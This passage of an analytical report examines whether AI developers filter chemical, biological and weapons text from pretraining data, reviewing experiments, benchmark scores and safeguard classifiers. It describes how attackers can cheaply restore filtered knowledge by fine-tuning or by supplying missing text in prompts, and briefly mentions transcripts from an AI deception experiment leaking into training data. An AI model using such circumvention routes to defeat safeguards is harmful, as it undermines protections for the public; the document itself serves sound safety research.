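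Subtracting the chance level is reasonable because filtering cannot prevent lucky guesses. If a model answers at random whenever it has not learned the answer, the unfiltered model learned the answers to about 11.6% of the questions and the filtered model about 7.7%. This is again a reduction of a third, but both percentages are low.

The fall is unlikely to be random noise. Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, and the fall is five times as large. On the same assumption, the relative reduction is 33%, give or take about six percentage points. The result is less certain if the margins leave out chance differences between training runs, and the team does not say whether they do.

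The choice of cut-off may have made the filter look slightly better than it is. Chen and colleagues tried several cut-offs and highlighted one that worked well on WMDP. Some of its advantage over the others may have been luck, so the reduction might be smaller on new questions. They had also used WMDP questions to generate the harmful documents for testing the classifiers, so the same benchmark influenced both the choice of classifier and the final measurement.

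### What WMDP leaves out

WMDP has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but none on nuclear or radiological weapons. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence about those two of the four CBRN categories the filter was meant to cover.

Even in biology, WMDP is only a proxy. Its creators left out questions directly about the most dangerous work because publishing them could cause harm. Anthropic had discussed this problem in May, when it tested its ASL-3 safeguards on several sets of questions. The safeguards blocked either the prompt or the answer in every case from the company's own trial on planning a biological attack, but in only 64.6% of cases from WMDP. Anthropic had not expected them to block all of WMDP, since much of it lies outside the specific threats the safeguards target.

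A filter aimed at those threats could therefore reduce truly dangerous knowledge more than it reduces WMDP scores. It could also reduce that knowledge less, if the classifier mostly recognised the kind of textbook question that WMDP contains. The 33% figure doesn't show which is true.

The experiment also did not measure uplift. Chen and colleagues did not ask people to plan anything with the filtered model, nor did they give it tools or test it on long tasks. Results from those kinds of test had worried Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. A model that gets only a third of four-option questions right would help a novice little even without filtering, so researchers would need a more capable model to show whether filtering reduces uplift. The team also left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by further training, which O'Brien and colleagues had tested that same month.

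### The effect on harmless abilities

Chen and colleagues tested whether filtering harmed the models' other abilities, covering general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code and prose. For code and prose they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At the chosen cut-off, none of these abilities fell significantly. The mathematics results were the least clear, because scores rose at some cut-offs and fell at others.

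The researchers expected filtering to hurt performance in chemistry and biology first, since those subjects are closest to the removed text. They compared their filters mainly on the trade-off between reducing weapons knowledge and preserving performance in those subjects. Performance there did not fall significantly, which is the most encouraging result of the experiment because it suggests that a classifier can separate at least some weapons text from ordinary science.

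However, the questions came from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, not current research. A filter could remove specialised papers on viruses without affecting a model's answers about cell biology. The researchers conclude that filtering can improve safety "without compromising usefulness", but their tests do not show that a filtered model would remain as useful to virologists or vaccine developers. Some losses may also have been too small to detect in a model of this size.

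*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien, welcomed the results, writing that two teams had reached the same broad conclusion with different methods. But O'Brien found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative results. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI had tested only halving several biology datasets, while the other two teams tried to remove the harmful documents themselves.

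### Did a capability finding prompt the experiment?

Chen and colleagues write in the introduction that they were motivated by the risk that people with basic technical backgrounds might use a model to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to reducing that risk. They add that unlearning is unreliable and can damage a model's other abilities, whereas filtering removes harmful data before the model trains on it.

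They do not mention Opus 4, ASL-3 or any worrying test result. The danger they describe is almost the same as the one in the policy's capability threshold, so the experiment and the ASL-3 decision had a common origin. But Anthropic adopted the policy in 2023, long before any of its models came close to that threshold, so it had a reason to study filtering regardless of its latest test results.

The researchers also propose filtering out material unrelated to weapons, such as AI research papers that describe how a model could deceive or sabotage its developers, hoping to make future models less able and less inclined to do so. This broader interest makes the work look more like a general research project than an urgent response to the biological tests of spring 2025.

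WMDP served in the project only as a measuring instrument, so its large role is no sign that a worrying score prompted the work.

Capability findings may still have contributed indirectly, through the classifier. Anthropic had developed constitutional classifiers to guard deployed models, and it sped up that work after the Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests in February. By the time Chen and colleagues needed to recognise CBRN text, the company had a method, a written definition of the harmful content and people who knew how to train a classifier. OpenAI's data filter had similarly drawn on its moderation tools, so at both companies earlier work on screening model outputs made it easier to filter training data.

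### When the work began

Anthropic has not said when the experiment started. The most useful clue is that the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate the test documents and to run the classifiers that needed the most compute. By August 2025 that model was more than a year old, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February and the Claude 4 models in May.

Researchers usually use one of the best models available when they begin. In February 2025 Anthropic still described the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of "our current models", in a passage about its classifier research that Willison quotes. If Chen and colleagues chose it because it was among the best available, they probably started before Opus 4 came out, and perhaps before Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

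The amount of work supports the same conclusion. The team had only about three months between the ASL-3 decision and publication to build and compare six kinds of classifier, scan a corpus, pretrain a series of models with different filters and cut-offs, and write up the results. A well-funded company could do this with medium-sized models if it moved quickly.

Neither clue is conclusive. The researchers may have kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet because earlier classifier work relied on it, or because they already had a version without refusals. The older model may also have been easier to get inside the company than Opus 4, whose weights were under stricter security.

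If the work began before May, the final Opus 4 results could not have prompted it, but earlier signs could have. Anthropic had warned in February that its next model would quite possibly need ASL-3 safeguards, and staff may have seen rising scores before then. The dates fit equally well with a project started because someone expected dangerous capabilities and one that began as ordinary safety research. The team's own description is closer to the second.

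### Did Anthropic filter any released model?

Chen and colleagues write that they "experimented with" removing CBRN information from their models' pretraining data. They describe only models they trained for the experiment, and they do not name a Claude model that used the filter or announce a plan to adopt it.

Outsiders had little other information. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), published five days before Anthropic's results, quotes Stella Biderman of EleutherAI on whether large AI companies filter their data in this way: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". Biderman thought the companies kept quiet about pretraining partly because of trade secrets and copyright risks, which would be reasons for silence whether or not Anthropic was using a filter. For Opus 4, Anthropic had disclosed only that its data cleaning included "classification",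 without saying what the classifiers looked for.

Anthropic's 2026 *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a method for confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part of a model. It says the company had "explored" filtering, which it calls "a blunt instrument". A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. If Anthropic wanted to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, it would have to pretrain two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the scale of its leading products. A company might therefore decide against a strict filter even if the filter worked.

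The same account mentions only classifiers and refusal training as ways companies currently limit access to dangerous knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the new method, adds user vetting but also leaves out data filtering. OpenAI had by then disclosed a CBRN filter for several models, so both lists were incomplete as descriptions of the industry, and they don't show that Anthropic did not filter.

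The two publications state that Anthropic had not applied the new method to its production models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues did not say the same about their filter. They may not have thought to, but the omission makes it more plausible that some form of filtering was used on a released model.

### Jerry Wei's account

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse of Anthropic's models, wrote on X that the company had "tried to filter this kind of data as well", but that this had not given it enough protection against misuse. The remark could be read as confirming an earlier attempt at filtering, but Wei probably made it in the first half of 2026. One researcher who replied referred to an August 2025 paper as last year's and hoped to do further work in the second half of 2026. The remark does not appear in Anthropic's September 2025 post on biological risk, the most obvious place to look for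 it.

The remark is less informative in context. Wei was explaining why Anthropic, after looking into pretraining filters for chemical and biological weapons, had decided they were not "the right fit". Removing only text directly about such weapons had fairly small effects. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists.

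Wei added that filtering would become less effective as models increasingly used tools to do their own research. The bracketed remark about "this kind of data" follows that point, and may refer to material that a model finds with its tools or to training data that teaches a model to do research. On either reading, it is not a clear statement that Anthropic had filtered weapons text from the pretraining corpus of a released Claude model.

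Wei's account as a whole is better evidence about the decision that followed the experiments. It shows that Anthropic seriously considered filtering as a defence but preferred classifier guards, which it could update when someone found a new jailbreak. The small effect of narrow filtering also fits the published fall of 2.9 points, although Wei drew a much less favourable conclusion than Chen and colleagues had. Wei gave no figures and did not say which experiments the account covered, so it is unclear whether Anthropic got worse results after August 2025 or only judged similar results by a higher standard.

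A participant in the online discussion of Wei's post claimed more specifically that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text from Opus 4's data to try to keep the model below the ASL-3 threshold, but could not then show that it was below it. If so, Anthropic would have used a filter because it expected a dangerous level of capability, the kind of causal link that its official publications lack. The timing is possible, because Anthropic was already preparing for a model that might need ASL-3 safeguards. A company also might not publicize an attempt that had not clearly worked.

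But the commenter gave no source, and Anthropic has published nothing that confirms the claim. Its two ASL-3 reports would have been natural places to mention such an attempt, at least to show that the company had tried to reduce the model's knowledge before relying on safeguards. Internal records of how Anthropic prepared Opus 4's pretraining data could show whether the claim is true.

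## August 2025 to November 2026: how well filtering works in later experiments

Chen and colleagues' experiment did not show how filtering would work in a larger model or whether an attacker could reverse it. O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI (a research group that releases open language models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, addressed both questions in a study published the same month. In later experiments, researchers made filtering more precise and harder to reverse, at least in small models. Most of these experiments used harmless subjects such as medicine as stand-ins for weapons knowledge, so they are better evidence about the method than about any company's filter.

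### How O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data

The team started with scientific papers that WMDP's creators had labelled as related to its biology questions. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted technical terms from the papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to those papers. The filter first checked documents for these terms and let about 92% into the corpus. A classifier then reviewed the rest. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document that failed the keyword check.

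In a test, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were real targets. Used alone, it removed 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. In the final stage of pretraining, which used more scientific and instructional text, adding the classifier cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers who mention filtering harmful data don't give precise figures like these. EleutherAI gives the gpt-oss model card as an example in its post about the study.

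Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed only in their training data, so the team could attribute differences in their scores to the filter. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining.

### What the filtered models had not learned

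Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected from random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also used a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each answer without being shown the others.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
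|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

If we count only the score above 25%, as Chen and colleagues did, the filter with the classifier removed half of the model's advantage on the multiple-choice questions:

(43.0 − 34.0) / (43.0 − 25) = 9.0 / 18.0 = 50%

Anthropic's filter had removed a third of the advantage, although the two teams used different models and questions. When the models rated each answer separately, both of O'Brien's filters removed nearly all of it. The multiple-choice score that remained after filtering may therefore have come partly from good guessing.

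The keyword-only filter removed more documents but was not clearly more effective. The model trained with it also had slightly less general knowledge. Because there was only one model for each filter, such small differences may be due to chance.

Even the unfiltered model was weak. The team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and did not train it to follow instructions or use tools. The experiment shows that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but, like Anthropic's, it did not measure uplift.

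### Retraining the filtered models

The team next imitated an attacker who downloads a filtered model and tries to teach it what it missed. They trained the models on 305 million tokens from the WMDP papers, over about 10,000 parameter updates. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering until the model was retrained, when it failed quickly, even if the new data was ordinary Wikipedia text. Training on Wikipedia did not improve the filtered models' scores, because it taught them none of the missing biology.

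The computing needed for retraining costs little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts one of these attacks at about $50 if the attacker already has the data, but collecting the data may be much harder. WMDP's creators spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, and a real weapons dataset would probably require rarer expertise. Filtering therefore mainly hinders people who cannot find or recognise the missing documents. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had removed.

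### When the model can look up the answer

Filtering did much less when the researchers gave the model the missing information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the WMDP papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they could use facts they had not learned in pretraining, and they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

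Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, because its user could search without it. The argument is convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so for a product like ChatGPT agent, which was good at finding and combining many sources.

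This weakness can be useful in a closed model. A developer could filter the pretraining data and then let the model consult a database of the missing material only when it answers trusted scientists.

### Did capability findings prompt the research?

The paper's introduction quotes a warning from Google DeepMind as well as those from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind expected that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months reach the company's critical level for helping novices. O'Brien and colleagues say that open-weight models tend to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones. If so, models that anyone can download would soon have similar abilities.

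Capability findings can lead to filtering indirectly. Worrying results at the companies give outside researchers a reason to test filters, and good test results give developers a reason to adopt them. But this cannot explain how OpenAI's filter began, because the company disclosed the GPT-4o filter a year before the study came out. O'Brien and colleagues cite several developers' filters as existing practice. The companies had started filtering before anyone published strong evidence that it worked for this kind of knowledge.

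They also discuss why filtering had worked less well against toxic language. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. The team suggests that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or compliant, whereas scientific facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove. If that is right, when OpenAI added CBRN to a list of moderation categories, it applied filtering to a kind of text that filtering handles better than hateful content.

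### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole article, even if only a few lines are harmful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford instead removed individual tokens. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

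A classifier labelled each token as medical or not using the words on both sides of it, which matters because a word such as "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better on larger models. At the largest size, a model trained with the placeholder predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The loss of ability is smaller than these ratios suggest, because a model's predictions improve slowly as computing increases. Still, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and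 did almost as well as unfiltered models in other subjects.

The protein study reports that Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter missed, or from a few that the model found with a search tool.

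They also found a problem for developers who combine document filtering with refusal training. When they trained the document-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused harmless questions almost as often. The model trained with the placeholder refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more harmless questions.

Rathi was affiliated with Anthropic and had support from its fellows programme, so at least one researcher connected to the company was still working on filtering after August 2025. This does not show that Anthropic used filtering for a released model.

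### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Any filter depends on a classifier that finds nearly all the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tests a method called selective gradient masking, which tolerates more classifier mistakes.

The developer reserves a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. When the classifier confidently labels a text as unwanted, training on that text changes only the reserved parameters. For some of the text labelled as harmless, the training program switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to work without them. Training on the rest of the text can change any parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

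This method still works fairly well when the classifier misses some text, because once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. The team showed this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. With ordinary filtering, the model learned much more Spanish as soon as even a little Spanish text slipped through.

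The team also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. For a given level of other knowledge, their method removed more biology than either a narrow filter or a wide one that also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. An attacker needed 350 updates to restore the biology after either their method or the wide filter, 325 after the narrow filter, and only 50 after a standard unlearning method.

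The team did not test dangerous knowledge because the models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The team expects the method, like filtering, to be weak when a user supplies the information in a prompt.

Shilov and colleagues list Anthropic among the developers that have adopted pretraining filters. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so this is a little more evidence that the company filtered a released model. But they do not name the model or say what the company removed. They may be referring to the general statement about data cleaning in the Claude 4 system card, which O'Brien and colleagues had cited in a similar list.

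### Training against the removed text

In *DETER*, a November paper from the Swiss university EPFL, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used some of the removed documents, which normally go unused, to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They filtered medical documents out of the corpus and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training updates, they applied one in the opposite direction, which made the model slightly worse at predicting a sample of the removed text.

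They then retrained the models on medical articles and counted how many tokens each needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such articles. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the model with added suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters, the model with suppression needed only three times as many. At the largest size, however, adding suppression caused a somewhat greater loss of biology knowledge than filtering alone.

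Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that even 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01% of the text in the model's pretraining. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien's filtered models withstood. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it could answer factual questions. The models and filters also differed. A claim that a filter resists a certain amount of retraining is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

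### Viral data in biological models

Some developers of specialised biological models have described what they excluded much more clearly than OpenAI has. Evo 2, a DNA model, had no training data from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, had a large set of viral proteins removed from its training data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) calls filtering the "safeguard of choice" for these models, which developers typically release with open weights. It mentions no worrying test result before either exclusion. The test it describes measured how the exclusion affected ESM3-open's ability to predict the effects of mutations, which fell substantially for viral proteins and very little for others. The exclusions therefore look more like a precaution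 before open release than a response to a capability finding, although the developers may have had earlier results that they did not publish.

The study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and several universities, tested how durable such filters are. The team trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some with viral data and some without. As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

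The loss in performance varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for most of it, and some other families showed almost none. A developer who looked only at the average could conclude that a filter worked for viruses it had barely affected.

In the 650-million-parameter models, a narrow filter that removed only the proteins of human-infecting viruses (0.11% of the data) had, on average, nearly two-thirds of the effect of the widest filter, which removed 4.8%. By contrast, Jerry Wei of Anthropic had described fairly small effects from narrow filtering of weapons text. One likely reason for the difference is that biological databases label each protein with its source organism, so developers can easily find the relevant data. Web pages have no such labels, and several may describe the same fact.

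But the effects of filtering were cheap to reverse. Retraining the largest protein model on the removed sequences restored its performance for less than $80 of computing, and most of the relevant sequences are public. Other researchers had already improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on excluded viral genomes. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

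### Why OpenAI saw so little effect

OpenAI had found no substantial effect from halving several biology datasets when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. This is consistent with the later experiments, mainly because OpenAI left so much of the biology data in. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the papers they were looking for, and the experiment with Spanish stories shows how much a model can learn from the little that a filter misses.

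The experiments also used different tests. O'Brien and colleagues, like Anthropic, mostly tested whether a model knew particular facts. Several of OpenAI's tests required long answers or troubleshooting, where reasoning can make up for some missing knowledge. The fine-tuned gpt-oss could also browse the web, and the experiment with abstracts suggests that browsing could hide much of a filter's effect.

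Model size is a less likely explanation. The larger of the two gpt-oss models has about 17 times as many parameters as O'Brien's, but in the experiments so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. Size would explain OpenAI's result only if this trend reverses above 5 billion parameters, as Rathi and Radford think possible. No one has published a comparison of filtered and unfiltered language models large enough to test this.

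### Which results confirm a developer's filter

Confirming that a filter works requires comparing models trained with and without it. The test of ESM3-open comes closest to this comparison for a model that a developer built for practical use. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that their filter worked in the research models they released. Anthropic's 33% reduction shows that its filter had some effect, but only in models it trained for the experiment.

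The work on token filtering, selective gradient masking and DETER is evidence only about methods. It gives developers reason to expect that a careful filter would work and ways to improve one, but none of these teams tested a filter from a commercial language model. The protein study is more directly relevant to Evo 2 and ESM3-open because it excluded similar data, though it used a different model.

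There is still no such test of OpenAI's CBRN filter. The nearest comparison is O'Brien's experiment, which also removed weapons-related documents from a language model's corpus. But OpenAI's filter covers four kinds of weapon and may remove a far narrower range of text, especially if it removes only text with little or no legitimate use, as the company wrote of its filtering for GPT-4.5. OpenAI could test its filter on small models for less than O'Brien and colleagues spent, and publish the scores without revealing what the filter removes.

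## September 2025 to December 2026: what developers did as the findings grew more serious

If capability findings cause developers to filter, more serious findings should lead to more filtering. Anthropic's 2026 record is a good test of this because its models became much better at biology and it published a lot about how it responded. It mostly strengthened its classifier guards and vetted the people who could use the models without those guards. It also disclosed that it had removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, but did not say when or whether a test result was the reason.

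### Stronger results in biology

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher threshold concerns better-resourced teams developing new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic no longer focused on nuclear and radiological weapons, because it thought getting the materials was a bigger obstacle to making them than getting the knowledge.

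By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed the scores that worried it in 2025. Their best scores on the two long virology tasks were 0.89 and 0.91, and anything above 0.8 counted as evidence that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic had not repeated its trial of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack since Claude Opus 4, so there is no later figure to compare with that model's 2.53-times uplift. Anthropic now gave ASL-3 safeguards to any model with similar or greater general capabilities, and kept the expensive trials for weaker models whose status was unclear.

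By April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Because it was much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic decided against a general release and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. The summary lists much the same safeguards as Anthropic adopted for ASL-3, but with more robust classifier guards.

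The most serious biological findings came in June, when Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. In one exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with specialists in language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the pairs included an expert in plant disease, but two of the other three did better than all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

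This suggests that the model can sometimes replace specialist knowledge. However, there were only six pairs, and none worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

Mythos 5 produced few original ideas and sometimes carried out plans after noticing that they were flawed. Five teams used it in an exercise about a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for new weapons but said this was "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models.

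The threshold had also changed. In February it covered a model that could "significantly help" a team develop a new weapon, but by June the model had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant uplift, so the model might well have crossed the February threshold. Counting crossed thresholds would therefore understate how much more serious the findings became. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only one way in which a model could be dangerous.

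### How the safeguards changed

In February 2026, Anthropic was reluctant to extend its safeguards to everything that might help someone develop a new weapon, because this could hold back useful life sciences research. It was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm.

Four months later, Anthropic went further. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that restrict access to advanced biological research. When they detect such a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also began a programme to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. It said it made these changes because of its concern about the new model, even though the model was officially below the threshold. This is good evidence that capability findings led to stronger safeguards.

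The models that Anthropic released over the following months show the same pattern.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Assessed ability to help develop new weapons | Biology guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Near the threshold | Wider |
| Fable 5.1 | September | Modest gains over Fable 5, below the threshold | Wider |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Similar to Fable 5.1 | Wider |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September | Well below Opus 5.5 | Narrower |
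| Haiku 5.5 | October | Well below Opus 5.5 | Narrower |

The safeguards widened or narrowed with the findings, but for every model in the table, Anthropic described the training data with almost the same general sentence about cleaning and filtering that it used in 2025. That sentence doesn't mention weapons text, so it leaves open whether Anthropic removed any.

The record looks much as it would if capability findings determined the safeguards but not the pretraining filtering. But Anthropic could have changed its filters many times without changing the sentence that describes them.

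Anthropic responded similarly to actual misuse. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported malicious activity it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse. The US broadcaster WDBO (2026) reported that some users had attempted research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic said it had used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and had shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

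### The training data Anthropic removed

However, after presenting the test results on new weapons in its February risk report, Anthropic noted that its "deliberate removal of some training data", which was meant to lower dangerous capabilities, had somewhat reduced the model's capabilities. It added that a sophisticated attacker who had the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning.

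The note follows results that are mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly released model. It therefore supports the claim that Anthropic filtered a released model much better than Jerry Wei's ambiguous remark or the unsourced claim about Opus 4 does. The note also gives Anthropic's reason for removing the data, which was worry about what the model would be able to do rather than ordinary content moderation.

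Still, the note does not show that a capability finding prompted the removal. Anthropic did not name a test result, and it may have acted on a forecast or on the general concern it had expressed since 2023. The findings on Opus 4 could have prompted the removal if Anthropic began it after activating ASL-3 in May 2025, but not if it had already been removing the data for years.

It is also unclear from the note what Anthropic removed. The note's placement suggests biological or chemical text, and the remark about fine-tuning suggests knowledge that a model would otherwise learn in pretraining. But Anthropic could have been referring to a later stage of training. A developer can make a model less dangerous by not training it on certain tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's weaker abilities in hacking and biological threats partly to "avoiding relevant training". Anthropic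 similarly wrote that any hacking ability in Claude Sonnet 5 probably came from its general capabilities and not from targeted training. Neither statement is evidence of a pretraining filter.

Anthropic mentioned the removal only as something that might have lowered the test scores, and did not list it among its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic treated data filtering the same way in 2025, that would explain why it did not mention a weapons filter in its ASL-3 reports, but it would not show that the company was using one then.

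Anthropic entirely redacted one safeguard in its February report for public safety. The safeguard could involve training data, but Anthropic mentioned elsewhere in the report that it removed data, so it would have had little reason to hide that measure here.

The amount of filtering may have been small. Anthropic wrote that the removal had "somewhat" reduced capabilities, and the models still exceeded several of the company's biological benchmarks. Without scores for a version trained on the removed data, outsiders cannot tell how much difference the removal made.

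### Why guards and vetted access may be more attractive

Many of Anthropic's customers need a model that knows a lot about biology. In February, one large life sciences company could give up to 10,000 people access without the usual safeguards. Anthropic was also willing to offer this access to US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. More than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's scientific literature search tools within four weeks. A broad filter on pretraining data would make the model worse for all these users.

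Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Guards let Anthropic offer a restricted version to the public and the full one to vetted partners, whereas a data filter would have required a second training run.

Guards are also easier to correct than data filters. If a data filter removes too much, the developer has to retrain the model to put the knowledge back. Anthropic admitted that it had made Fable 5's new classifiers broad so that it could launch the model sooner, and said it would make them more precise later. In the meantime, a biologist whose harmless question set off a classifier could usually get an answer from the older model. Guards cost money to run because they check every conversation, and Anthropic repeatedly changed its own to make them cheaper and more robust.

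The kind of ability Anthropic found may matter even more. Some of its most advanced tests used unpublished genetic sequences, which Mythos 5 could not have memorised from its training data. In one, the model had to work out how a set of sequences related to a measured property, then predict that property for other sequences. On average, it scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants. Filtering out documents that contain particular facts would do little to prevent this ability, although a much wider filter might weaken the background knowledge the model uses.

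Human testers also generally had web search and research tools, which can supply what a filter removes, and they praised the model's command of the scientific literature. More serious findings could therefore make filtering less attractive if they come from reasoning and research skills that a filter cannot easily remove. The simple prediction that more serious findings lead to more filtering would then fail, even though the findings could still affect a developer's decisions.

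One reason to filter anyway is that a stolen model would have no safeguards. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5 without safeguards. But an attacker able to steal the weights could probably also fine-tune the model, and Anthropic thought this might restore what filtering had removed. Filtering would be more useful if the stolen weights spread to people with less expertise.

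Other developers may have reached similar conclusions about guards. Anthropic wrote in February that some companies had adopted biological classifiers like its own, citing OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Adopting classifiers does not show that these companies had decided against filtering, because OpenAI had used both.

### Failures of guards and filters

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, revealed a serious gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the records that would have exposed the problem.

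Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless thought it more likely than before that it had missed similar problems. It also raised its estimate of the chemical and biological risk that its models had posed in February, from very low to low.

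This is a good argument for having a data filter as well as guards. Changing a setting by mistake doesn't restore facts that were filtered out of the training data, so the contractors would have been using a less knowledgeable model throughout those eleven months.

But data filters can fail unnoticed too. Anthropic had already found transcripts from its experiment on AI deception in Opus 4's pretraining data. Mowshowitz quotes its admission in the August report that many of them had entered its training data again. Some websites had copied the transcripts before Anthropic added the markers meant to keep them out. The filters meant to remove them were also misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. Anthropic suspected that every production model with a knowledge cutoff after December 2024 had been trained on at least some of them.

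These transcripts were unrelated to weapons, and they should have been fairly easy to recognise because Anthropic had published them itself. Dangerous scientific text comes from many sources and has no such markers. Anthropic's weapons filtering may have worked better, but a company's statement that it filtered its data does not prove that the filter worked. A developer can switch a guard back on, but by the time anyone discovers that a filter failed, the model has already learned the material.

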